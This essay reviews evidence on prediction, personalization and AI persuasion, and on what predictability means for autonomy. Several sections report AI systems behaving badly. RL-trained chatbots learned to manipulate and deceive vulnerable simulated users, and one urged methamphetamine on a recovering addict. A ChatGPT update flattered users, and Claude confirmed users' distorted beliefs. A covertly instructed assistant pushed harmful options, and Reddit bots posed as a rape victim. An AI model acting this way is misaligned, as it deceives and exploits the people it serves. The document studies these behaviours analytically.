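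Instacart replied that the tests were random and used no personal data, demographics or records of behavior. If so, the study found price differences but not personalization. Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) put the possible cost to a family at up to $1,200 a year, but if prices were random, a family would have received low prices as well as high ones.

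Random price tests could still be a step toward personalized prices. They measure how price affects purchases, and a retailer that linked the results to purchase histories could find the groups of shoppers who respond least to price. The published results of the Instacart study don't indicate that anyone did this.

### Feeds and compulsive use

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury found that the companies had harmed her health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the damages at $6 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July. The verdict rests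 on evidence about one plaintiff, so it doesn't show how many other users the same design has harmed.

In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission cited endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok disputed the finding.

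Most of these features would work on a user the system knows nothing about. Endless scrolling and autoplay exploit people's tendency to continue when nothing prompts them to stop, much as a default search engine benefits from inertia. Only the recommendations clearly require a model of the individual. Neither the verdict nor the Commission's finding separates the effects of the recommendations from those of the other features, so we can't tell from them how much of the harm, if any, comes from personalization.

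Experiments that switch off a feed's ranking can show how it affects users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved a random group of consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram for three months around the 2020 American election. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But the change had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

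The ranking made a considerable difference to time spent, the outcome that matters most in the addiction cases. The result for attitudes is less general than it looks. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group was not using the usual feed. Three months is also short compared with the years many participants had already spent with a ranked feed.

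In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved toward conservative positions on several current issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. If so, experiments that remove personalization for a few weeks underestimate its influence, because people still follow the accounts it led them to. Neither switch significantly changed party identification or hostility toward the other side.

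### Training that rewards an easier audience

These effects can occur without a company planning them. If it trains its software with reinforcement learning, the software may earn more reward by changing the user. Suppose a service has few documentaries, so it satisfies a viewer who likes them on only 40 percent of evenings, while it satisfies thriller fans on 60 percent. Suppose also that three evenings of thrillers, each with a 10 percent chance of satisfying her, would turn her into a thriller fan. Software that maximizes only tonight's satisfaction recommends a documentary, because 40 percent is better than 10. Over 20 evenings, however, documentaries would satisfy her on an average of 20 × 0.4 = 8 evenings, and thrillers on 3 × 0.1 + 17 × 0.6 = 10.5. Software that maximizes satisfaction over all 20 evenings would therefore change her taste, and the company would measure an increase in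 satisfaction.

Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement over many steps shifted those tastes in ways that made the users easier to satisfy. The researchers then trained a model on the users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their tastes. They penalized recommenders that moved tastes too far from a path considered safe, such as how the tastes would have developed without interference. The penalized recommenders avoided the manipulative shifts and still generated engagement.

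The evidence is a simulation in which the researchers wrote the rule for how tastes change. It shows that the incentive exists and that software can find it. It doesn't show whether real tastes change so easily, and the feed experiments suggest that at least some political attitudes don't.

Training language models on users' approval creates a similar incentive. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chatbots with reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy conversations and booking help. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users who rewarded them for it. One chatbot told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

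Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to single them out and behaved properly with everyone else. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer wins approval 60 percent of the time, while a manipulative one wins it 90 percent of the time from the vulnerable 2 percent and 20 percent of the time from everyone else. Manipulating everybody would reduce average approval to 21.4 percent, but manipulating only the vulnerable would raise it from 60 to 60.6 percent. The training therefore favors using cues about the individual, and because the average barely moves, a developer who watches only the average would probably miss the manipulation. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

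These users were simulated too, and the model was small by today's standards. But a milder version has occurred in a deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later explained that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The flattery reached users in general, and OpenAI reported no targeting of vulnerable people.

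### A million and a half conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the largest study of how assistants affect real users. It analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Other Claude models rated this risk in each conversation from none to severe, so researchers did not have to read private chats.

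Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort a person's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

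The study is an observational audit by the company that makes Claude, and it found little sign that Claude set out to steer users. In the most common pattern, users sought confirmation and Claude supplied it, for example by agreeing that ordinary technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them. Other users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the answers word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048 percent of conversations, the raters found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent that a user had taken an action at odds with their values. These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret taking advice don't return to the chat to say so.

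About one conversation in 300 included signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common where users were more vulnerable. However, the same model rated both from the same text, so a desperate tone may have raised both scores. When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 percent were within one level, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

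In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that scores answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. So the incentive in Williams's simulation also exists among real users, at least for approval given on the spot, though the study doesn't show that Claude learned to exploit it. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

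### Whether assistants make people more regular

A system that predicts people may also make them easier to predict if they come to accept its predictions as their choices. Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, has studied this in assistants that choose on a person's behalf. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (June 2026), she argues that language models homogenize decisions because they predict the most likely next word, which is "by definition" average. The results of her own experiments are more complicated.

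Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, measured two things. *Distinctiveness* is how unpopular a person's choices are among other people. *Diversity* is how widely the choices range, which the researchers measured partly with entropy. With p the share of choices in each of k categories, it is

diversity = −Σ p log2 p / log2 k

Someone who divides their viewing equally among four genres scores 1, and someone who spends 70 percent of it on one genre and 10 percent on each of the others scores 0.68. Lower diversity makes the genre of the next choice easier to guess, so a low score is close to regularity as defined here.

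In the first study, the researchers used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. They repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that a person already followed and asked it to pick one. A generic version knew nothing about the person, while a personalized version had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, they also picked one page from each pair at random. Both versions favored popular pages, the generic one more strongly. But the personalized version reduced the spread across topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic version.

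The second study compared an assistant's picks with fresh choices by 348 people, who each selected 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from catalogs of 150. The generic assistant again chose far more popular items than people did, but from a slightly wider range of categories. The personalized assistant's choices were less popular than people's own, the opposite of what Matz's remark suggests. Its range of topics matched theirs, but its choices were modestly narrower when measured by how similar the items were to each other.

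A generic assistant thus relies on regularities across a population and makes people more like each other, while a personalized one relies on an individual's regularities and can make that person more like their own past. Narrowing was stronger when the assistant chose one item at a time and when it knew what the person had chosen in the same field. An assistant that orders a film every Friday based on the person's earlier films meets both conditions.

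For some participants, ChatGPT only sorted the catalog, either generically or by the person's profile, and left the choice to them. The sorting made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their selections were. The contrast with search results, where order strongly affected clicks, may be due to the task. Participants had to choose at least ten items and could browse all 150, whereas someone searching usually wants one answer quickly.

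Both studies compare sets of choices, and nobody had to watch the films the assistant picked. A person might get bored with a narrow selection and ask for something different, or might gradually stop looking elsewhere. To find out whether assistants make people's own behavior more regular, researchers would need to follow users for months and compare their later unaided choices with those of people who had kept choosing for themselves.

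## Does knowing the individual make an AI more persuasive?

Keeping personal data from an AI protects people from being persuaded only to the extent that the data make the AI more persuasive. Experiments so far suggest that personal data make it slightly more persuasive, and that the amount of information the AI gives people matters much more. But nearly all of these experiments tested brief encounters with an AI that knew only a few facts about the person.

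### Ads matched to personality

Before chatbots, the best-known evidence came from advertising. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people on Facebook. They used people's digital traces to estimate how extraverted or open to new experiences they were, and wrote ads to match. Matching ads drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than ads that did not match or that ignored personality. In a test with a puzzle game, the British Psychological Society reported, people were 1.3 times as likely to click on an ad written for introverts as on one that promised "intense action", and 1.2 times as likely to buy the game.

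The way platforms deliver ads may partly explain these figures. An advertiser chooses a target group, but the platform's software decides which members of the group see each ad, favoring those likely to respond. If it shows the matching ad to keener shoppers, that ad will get more clicks even if its wording makes no difference. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a study that demonstrated this problem in a live test, and warns that a platform's comparison of two ads does not support causal conclusions the way a randomized experiment does.

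The effects were also small in absolute terms. If three people in a thousand click on an ordinary ad, a 40 percent increase brings that to about four. *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, from the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research center in Australia, analyzed 3.1 million showings of the ads and found that people clicked on them less often than on the average Facebook ad. In some comparisons, the mismatched ads did better than the matching ones.

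Language models have made it easy to write a separate message for each person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in which messages that ChatGPT matched to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more influential than unmatched messages. Knowing about the tactic may not protect people much. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), political ads matched to personality kept an advantage even when pop-ups warned people about the targeting.

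All of these were single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raised the possibility that personal data would help more in a conversation, where a model can adjust its argument as it goes.

### Debates with and without a profile

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 900 people in 600 online debates. Each participant spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

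When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher. However, the comparison was with human opponents who had no profile, so it changes both the debater and the data. GPT-4 without a profile raised the odds by 21.9 percent, a gain that could easily be chance. The value of the profile to GPT-4 is the ratio of the two:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

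The profile raised the odds by an estimated 49 percent, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a loss of 2.9 percent to a gain of 127.6 percent. The original article called this gain statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error and that the p-value is 0.07, not 0.04. They now write that the comparison can't establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

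The larger number is still cited as the effect of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, cites the 81.2 percent as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data". It also describes a consensus that personalization is decisive, but no such consensus exists. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalization, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts the positive results with large studies that found personalization had little benefit over a good generic prompt.

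Two details make the debate results hard to generalize. Human opponents who had the profile did no better than those who didn't, so the data helped only debaters with some skill in using them. Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and a model that can't present many facts may gain more from choosing the right one for its opponent.

### What adds more than personal data

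In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models could write at length. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

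The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers trained models on such data along with nine demographic and political facts, including age and party. The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points, and using personal data added an average of 0.43 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

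| What the researchers varied | Additional shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| A reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model added to open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

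The *reward model* in the table is software that scores at least a dozen possible replies at each turn for predicted persuasiveness and picks the highest-scoring one. It learned from 56,283 conversations with other people, so even without personal data it could use what tends to work across a population. It made open models considerably more persuasive but added little to commercial ones, where its benefit was not much larger than that of personal data.

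Telling the model to supply facts was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. Two strategies that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These were *moral reframing*, which appeals to the listener's values, and *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness among the conditions.

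Greater persuasiveness came with somewhat lower accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than it was with the ordinary information prompt.

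Despite these results, a persuader may still gain from knowing whom it is talking to. People reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and every model in the study could respond to what they wrote. The 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to that. Someone who hides their history from a chatbot but explains at length why they oppose a new railway has still given it much of what it could use.

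Personal data could also be more useful for choosing whom to talk to than for choosing what to tell them. Participants who initially disagreed with the position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. A campaign that can hold only a limited number of conversations could therefore gain far more by finding people who disagree with it than by tailoring its arguments. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because people who start near the bottom have more room to move up. But the college that sent reminders about financial aid faced a similar choice, which also depended on who would respond.

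### Against debaters and fundraisers

If the advantage comes from information, an AI should be able to beat skilled human persuaders without knowing anything special about the listener. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments where AI and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The persuaders and the people they talked to were strangers, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, the conversations were about British policy issues and lasted 14 minutes on average.

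| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. To prepare for a second attempt, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

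The researchers then limited the AI to replies of human length, written at human speed. It had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed because it changed both together, but it is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from the volume of information it produced.

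Human persuaders who relied on stories, on their partner's values or on open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 groups defined by traits such as age or politics, and was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue. Responding to many apparently relevant facts therefore seems to be a tendency common across the population.

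In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI was compared with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Relative to an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that we may learn little about real donations from fractions of a pound. That seems right about the amounts, although participants did give up actual money.

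People also seem to argue less when they know they are talking to a machine, and this shared habit may add to the effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in arguing with something whose position they considered fixed. This habit would help an assistant with no data about its user as much as one with a full profile.

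### Argument and manipulation

An AI that argues openly for a policy gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Simon uses this to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which gets around a person's judgment by deceiving them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* examined manipulation in a trial with 233 people. Each participant considered three invented situations, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict, and each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, another was instructed to covertly push a harmful option, and a third had the same goal as the second plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and urgency.

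In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42 percent of cases with the covert assistant and 13 percent with the helpful one. For purchases, the abstract gives 62 and 36 percent but the results section gives 61 and 28, so the size of that effect is uncertain. The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched. It may have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice, since 29 percent of participants in the purchasing situations mentioned signs of one, compared with 13 percent for the covert assistant without the list. Most people still called both assistants helpful.

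The trial did not vary what the assistants knew about the participants, so it can't show whether personal data would have made the assistants more effective. It does suggest that a hidden goal is enough to do harm when people believe the assistant is a neutral adviser. The situations were hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money.

The line between argument and manipulation is less clear when an AI makes many claims quickly. Someone who receives 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, including the time they spend writing. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no bearing on whether people felt it had made things up. People could in principle reject such claims, but few can check them at that speed. A model that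 presents true and relevant facts at this rate could still leave someone better informed, and whether it does depends mostly on the company that trains and instructs it.

Personal knowledge might matter more for honest persuasion than for deception or for persuading with large numbers of facts. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits both sides and truthfully show them how it benefits them. An AI that knew a family's budget, car and travel plans could presumably find more such actions than one that knew nothing about them. It could, for example, sell them suitable tires without deceiving them. The experiments on political opinions don't test this, because the researchers chose the position in advance and the model could choose only how to argue for it. Personal information is more useful to a model that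 can also choose what to propose.

### Outside the laboratory

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found very little effect of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026, where it should have been visible if AI is this persuasive. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and about 90 percent of the money was Republican. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

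This is weak evidence about conversation. Many things affect an election, the loss might have been larger without the ads, and an ad is a one-way message. In the 2025 experiments, talking with a model shifted opinions by 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message it had written.

Tadepalli's evidence on chatbots that text voters is more to the point. One campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied at all. Between 10 and 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, much longer than people talked in the experiments. Suppose that everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, about what the AI achieved against the debaters. The average shift across all the targeted voters would be

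0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.22 points

The same problem appears in Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* feature. It reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention, usually for a fee. Tadepalli thinks they also hold their opinions less firmly than people who would refuse. Covert operations have had trouble finding an audience too. None of the five foreign influence campaigns in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

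Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, similarly places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. The estimate covers much more than debate, including building relationships and capturing attention, and it relies more on an overall impression of the real world than on the experiments. Linch also gives the best counterexample. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more successful than about 98 percent of the forum's users, but they also lied freely. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor.

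So AI can change minds outside a paid survey. But the people on that forum had asked for arguments, which fits the view that attention is the scarce resource. Cost estimates also support this view. Simon cites a calculation that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75 once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The chatbot is cheaper, but most of the remaining work is getting people to talk to it.

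A company whose assistant people already consult does not have this difficulty. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with chatbots every week, and some of them talk about politics. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases where an AI controls a platform, and we can learn little about those cases from the failure of campaign texts. A user who asks which phone plan to buy has chosen the topic and is already giving the assistant their attention. The companies that run the assistants could measure how often such answers change what people buy, but outsiders mostly can't.

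### An assistant that has known someone for years

These experiments used little personal data. In Salvi's study, opponents had six demographic facts about the person they were debating, and the models in the 2025 study had at most the person's opinion, a paragraph explaining it and nine facts about them. In the Shenzhen forecasts, people's own past movements were far more useful than demographic facts. The equivalent for persuasion would be a record of which arguments had changed a person's mind before. An assistant that remembers years of conversations might have such a record, but no experiment described here gave a model anything similar.

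Such an assistant might also have earned the person's trust. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were all strangers, while messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. But people's feelings about a persuader don't reliably predict its influence. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave. Familiarity could even make an assistant less persuasive if the user has noticed its mistakes or the products it keeps recommending.

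No long-run trial seems to have tested whether an assistant that remembers its user changes the user's opinions or purchases more than one that doesn't. The longest-term evidence comes from follow-ups to brief conversations. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after they had discussed the policy issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

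This decay is reassuring about a single conversation but less so about an assistant that people use every day. In the 2025 study, around 40 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o was still there after a month. Suppose a monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift would eventually level off at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

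just after each conversation, and at 6.7 points just before the next. Nothing in this calculation requires a profile. It does assume that the effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research, and a user who hears the same case every month might just as well get tired of it.

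## Does being predictable make a person less autonomous?

Influence does not always make a choice less one's own. If a guest goes home early because a friend mentions that the last bus leaves at ten, the guest has still decided for good reasons. So a company that changes what people do does not necessarily reduce their *autonomy*, the governing of one's choices by reasons and values one accepts as one's own. In *Autonomy by Algorithm?*, the legal theorist Auer describes the fear that a person whom algorithms can read becomes "calculable, predictable and unfree". Auer finds it paradoxical that people still regard themselves as fully autonomous while others can predict how they will use their autonomy.

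The argument behind this fear has three premises:

1. Companies can predict a person's choices.
2. Anyone who can predict a person's choices can arrange the options so that the person chooses as they wish.
3. If someone has arranged the options in this way, the resulting choice is less the person's own.

It would follow that predictable people are less autonomous, at least when a company takes an interest in them.

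Companies can predict some choices well, such as when a woman will open her video app, and others badly, such as which film she will pick. This does not necessarily defeat the argument, since a company may need to predict only a few choices to profit.

Being able to predict a person's choice doesn't necessarily mean being able to change it. A waiter can predict perfectly that someone who never drinks will turn down the wine, but no price or wording on the wine list will change the order. For some choices, a company can learn how to influence people by running experiments on its own app.

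The last premise is too broad, because other people's actions always affect a person's options. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) repeats an example in which someone takes the last seat at a bar, so the next customer has to stand or drink elsewhere. Under liberal political theory, this isn't wrong. Adding prediction doesn't obviously make it wrong either. A café owner who has a regular's order ready at eight has predicted her choice and made one option easier, and the regular may be grateful. If a company does wrong by arranging people's options, the wrong must involve more than predicting their choices and affecting their options.

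### Promise-keepers and dice

A friend who always keeps promises is highly predictable because the friend has firm values and acts on them. A man who lets dice settle everything he does is unpredictable, but he doesn't govern himself. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) note in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that Kant counted arbitrary choice, made without considered reasons, as a failure of self-rule, along with blind obedience and acting on every whim. Someone may have good reasons to leave an occasional decision to chance, but then the decision is autonomous because of those reasons, not because of the dice.

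Standard accounts of autonomy do not require unpredictability. *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* (Danaher, 2019) adapts three conditions for autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous person is rational enough to plan, has an adequate range of options, and is independent, meaning free from coercion and manipulation. Someone who predictably keeps promises can meet all three conditions.

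Habits are a harder case, because people seldom think about them. Susser and colleagues reply that people need not reflect on every act, as long as they could in principle reflect on their motives and endorse them. The woman who watches videos at eleven every night passes this test if she would, on reflection, be glad to spend the half hour that way. A problem gambler who bets every night at eleven may fail it. Their logs would be equally regular, so regularity alone is poor evidence of whether a person is autonomous.

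Someone who reliably keeps promises can still be exploited. A neighbor who wants help moving house only needs to get a promise out of them at a weak moment. Firm values are hard to change, but other people can still use them. So predictability does not in itself reduce autonomy, but it can make it easier for others to reduce it.

### A late-night offer

Suppose the woman with the video app is offered a year's subscription for $80 at half past eleven at night. The offer is good only that night, and she can accept it with one tap. The company chose the time because it had found in tests that viewers with histories like hers accept more often when they are tired. She accepts, and in the morning she isn't sure why. Philosophers and legal scholars have given at least four accounts of what might be wrong here.

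Susser and colleagues would call the late-night offer manipulation, which they define as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The woman can see the offer, but she couldn't easily find out that the company timed it for when she was tired. Susser and colleagues condemn a close parallel, in which a psychiatrist's ads reach people suspected of depression only at the hours when they probably feel worst. The offer may lead the woman to buy something she didn't want, and even if she did want it, she acted partly for a reason she wouldn't recognize as hers.

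They consider hidden influence harmful even when the manipulator is kind. If the company secretly recommended duller programs after midnight to get her to sleep, she would be better rested but understand her own behavior less. A large enough benefit could justify this, but they expect such cases to be rare. The word "intentionally" is a problem for their definition, because reinforcement learning could arrive at the late-night timing without anyone at the company planning it. It would stretch the word's meaning to say that the company intends the result once it has seen the sales figures and left the software running.

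Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, give more weight to power. They imagine a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, but she is still unfree because he could have refused. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, they argue that freedom requires interference to be "robustly" absent, meaning it would stay absent even if the powerful party turned hostile. This supports a complaint against the video app company even before it sends an offer. If the company could start exploiting the woman's tiredness whenever it liked, and nobody could hold it to account, she would depend on its goodwill. The comparison is limited because the husband can stop his wife from voting, while the company can't make the woman tap and she can delete the app. How far the company dominates her depends largely on how much she would lose by leaving.

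Danaher adds the idea of *micro-domination*, taken from Tom O'Shea's work on disability. It occurs when others impose many decisions on a person that are each too small to contest in court but together have a major effect on that person's life. Hardly anyone would sue over an $80 subscription, but a person who gets their routes, news, films and purchases through AI systems might have a stronger complaint about the combined effect.

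Rubel and colleagues think a free person needs what they call quality of agency as well as freedom from domination. Quality of agency includes having authentic desires and having formed them competently. They apply this to Uber, whose driver app by default lines up the next passenger before the current ride ends. They see little wrong with that, because the setting is fairly transparent and drivers may have their own reasons to want it. But they object to a bonus scheme that places drivers in tiers from bronze to platinum based on how many rides they completed in the previous week. One driver did 94 rides in about three days and spoke of always "chasing platinum". By the same reasoning, a nightly reminder that the woman could easily switch off would be acceptable, but a discount that grew at unpredictable moments to keep her awake would not.

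Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, asks what happens when a company acts on a single description of a person. Hildebrandt uses "incomputable" to mean that analysts can always model the same life in several ways, and that people develop partly by responding to the different ways in which others address them. People can be incomputable in this sense and still be predictable, so a high score for predicting their movements would be no objection. The woman's log fits an impulsive shopper, but it also fits a new mother who is up for a feed, or someone with only half an hour a day to herself. If the company settles on the impulsive shopper, it will show her bargains every night, she will buy some of them, and the description will seem correct. Hildebrandt calls this *overdetermination* and argues that it can diminish a person's agency whether or not the inference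 is right, because the company acts on the inference by rearranging the person's surroundings.

A model can also be accurate and still mislead. Hildebrandt cites software for pneumonia patients that performed well on hospital data but treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma had probably done well in the records because hospitals routinely admitted them. Auer adds that companies also profile customers by group criteria, such as gender, address and financial history, that a customer can't change by behaving differently. The woman might stop buying at night and keep getting the offers because her neighbors still do. Hildebrandt's account explains what is wrong with years of such offers better than what is wrong with one, but there is so far little direct evidence on how much profiles narrow people over that time.

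Yeung is concerned about the continual adjustment. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, and does nothing more to a driver who bounces over it. But if a driver ignores Google Maps, it works out a new route from the car's current position. Yeung calls this adjustable kind of influence a *hypernudge*. Unlike an ordinary nudge, it keeps changing in response to the person's own behavior and to trends across the population, and it sends data back to the company for other uses. If the woman dismisses the offer on Monday, Tuesday's may arrive fifteen minutes later in the day with different wording, and her refusals help the company find a version she will accept.

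Yeung argues that asking for consent can't make this legitimate. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and one study estimated that reading them all would take a person 244 hours a year. People also can't give informed consent to uses the company hasn't thought of yet, and agreeing to data processing is different from agreeing to deception. These points seem right, but Yeung's description of hypernudges as "extraordinarily powerful" is less well supported, since the paper doesn't measure their effect. In the contest to steer people's choices between two squares, reacting to the individual added only a few percentage points.

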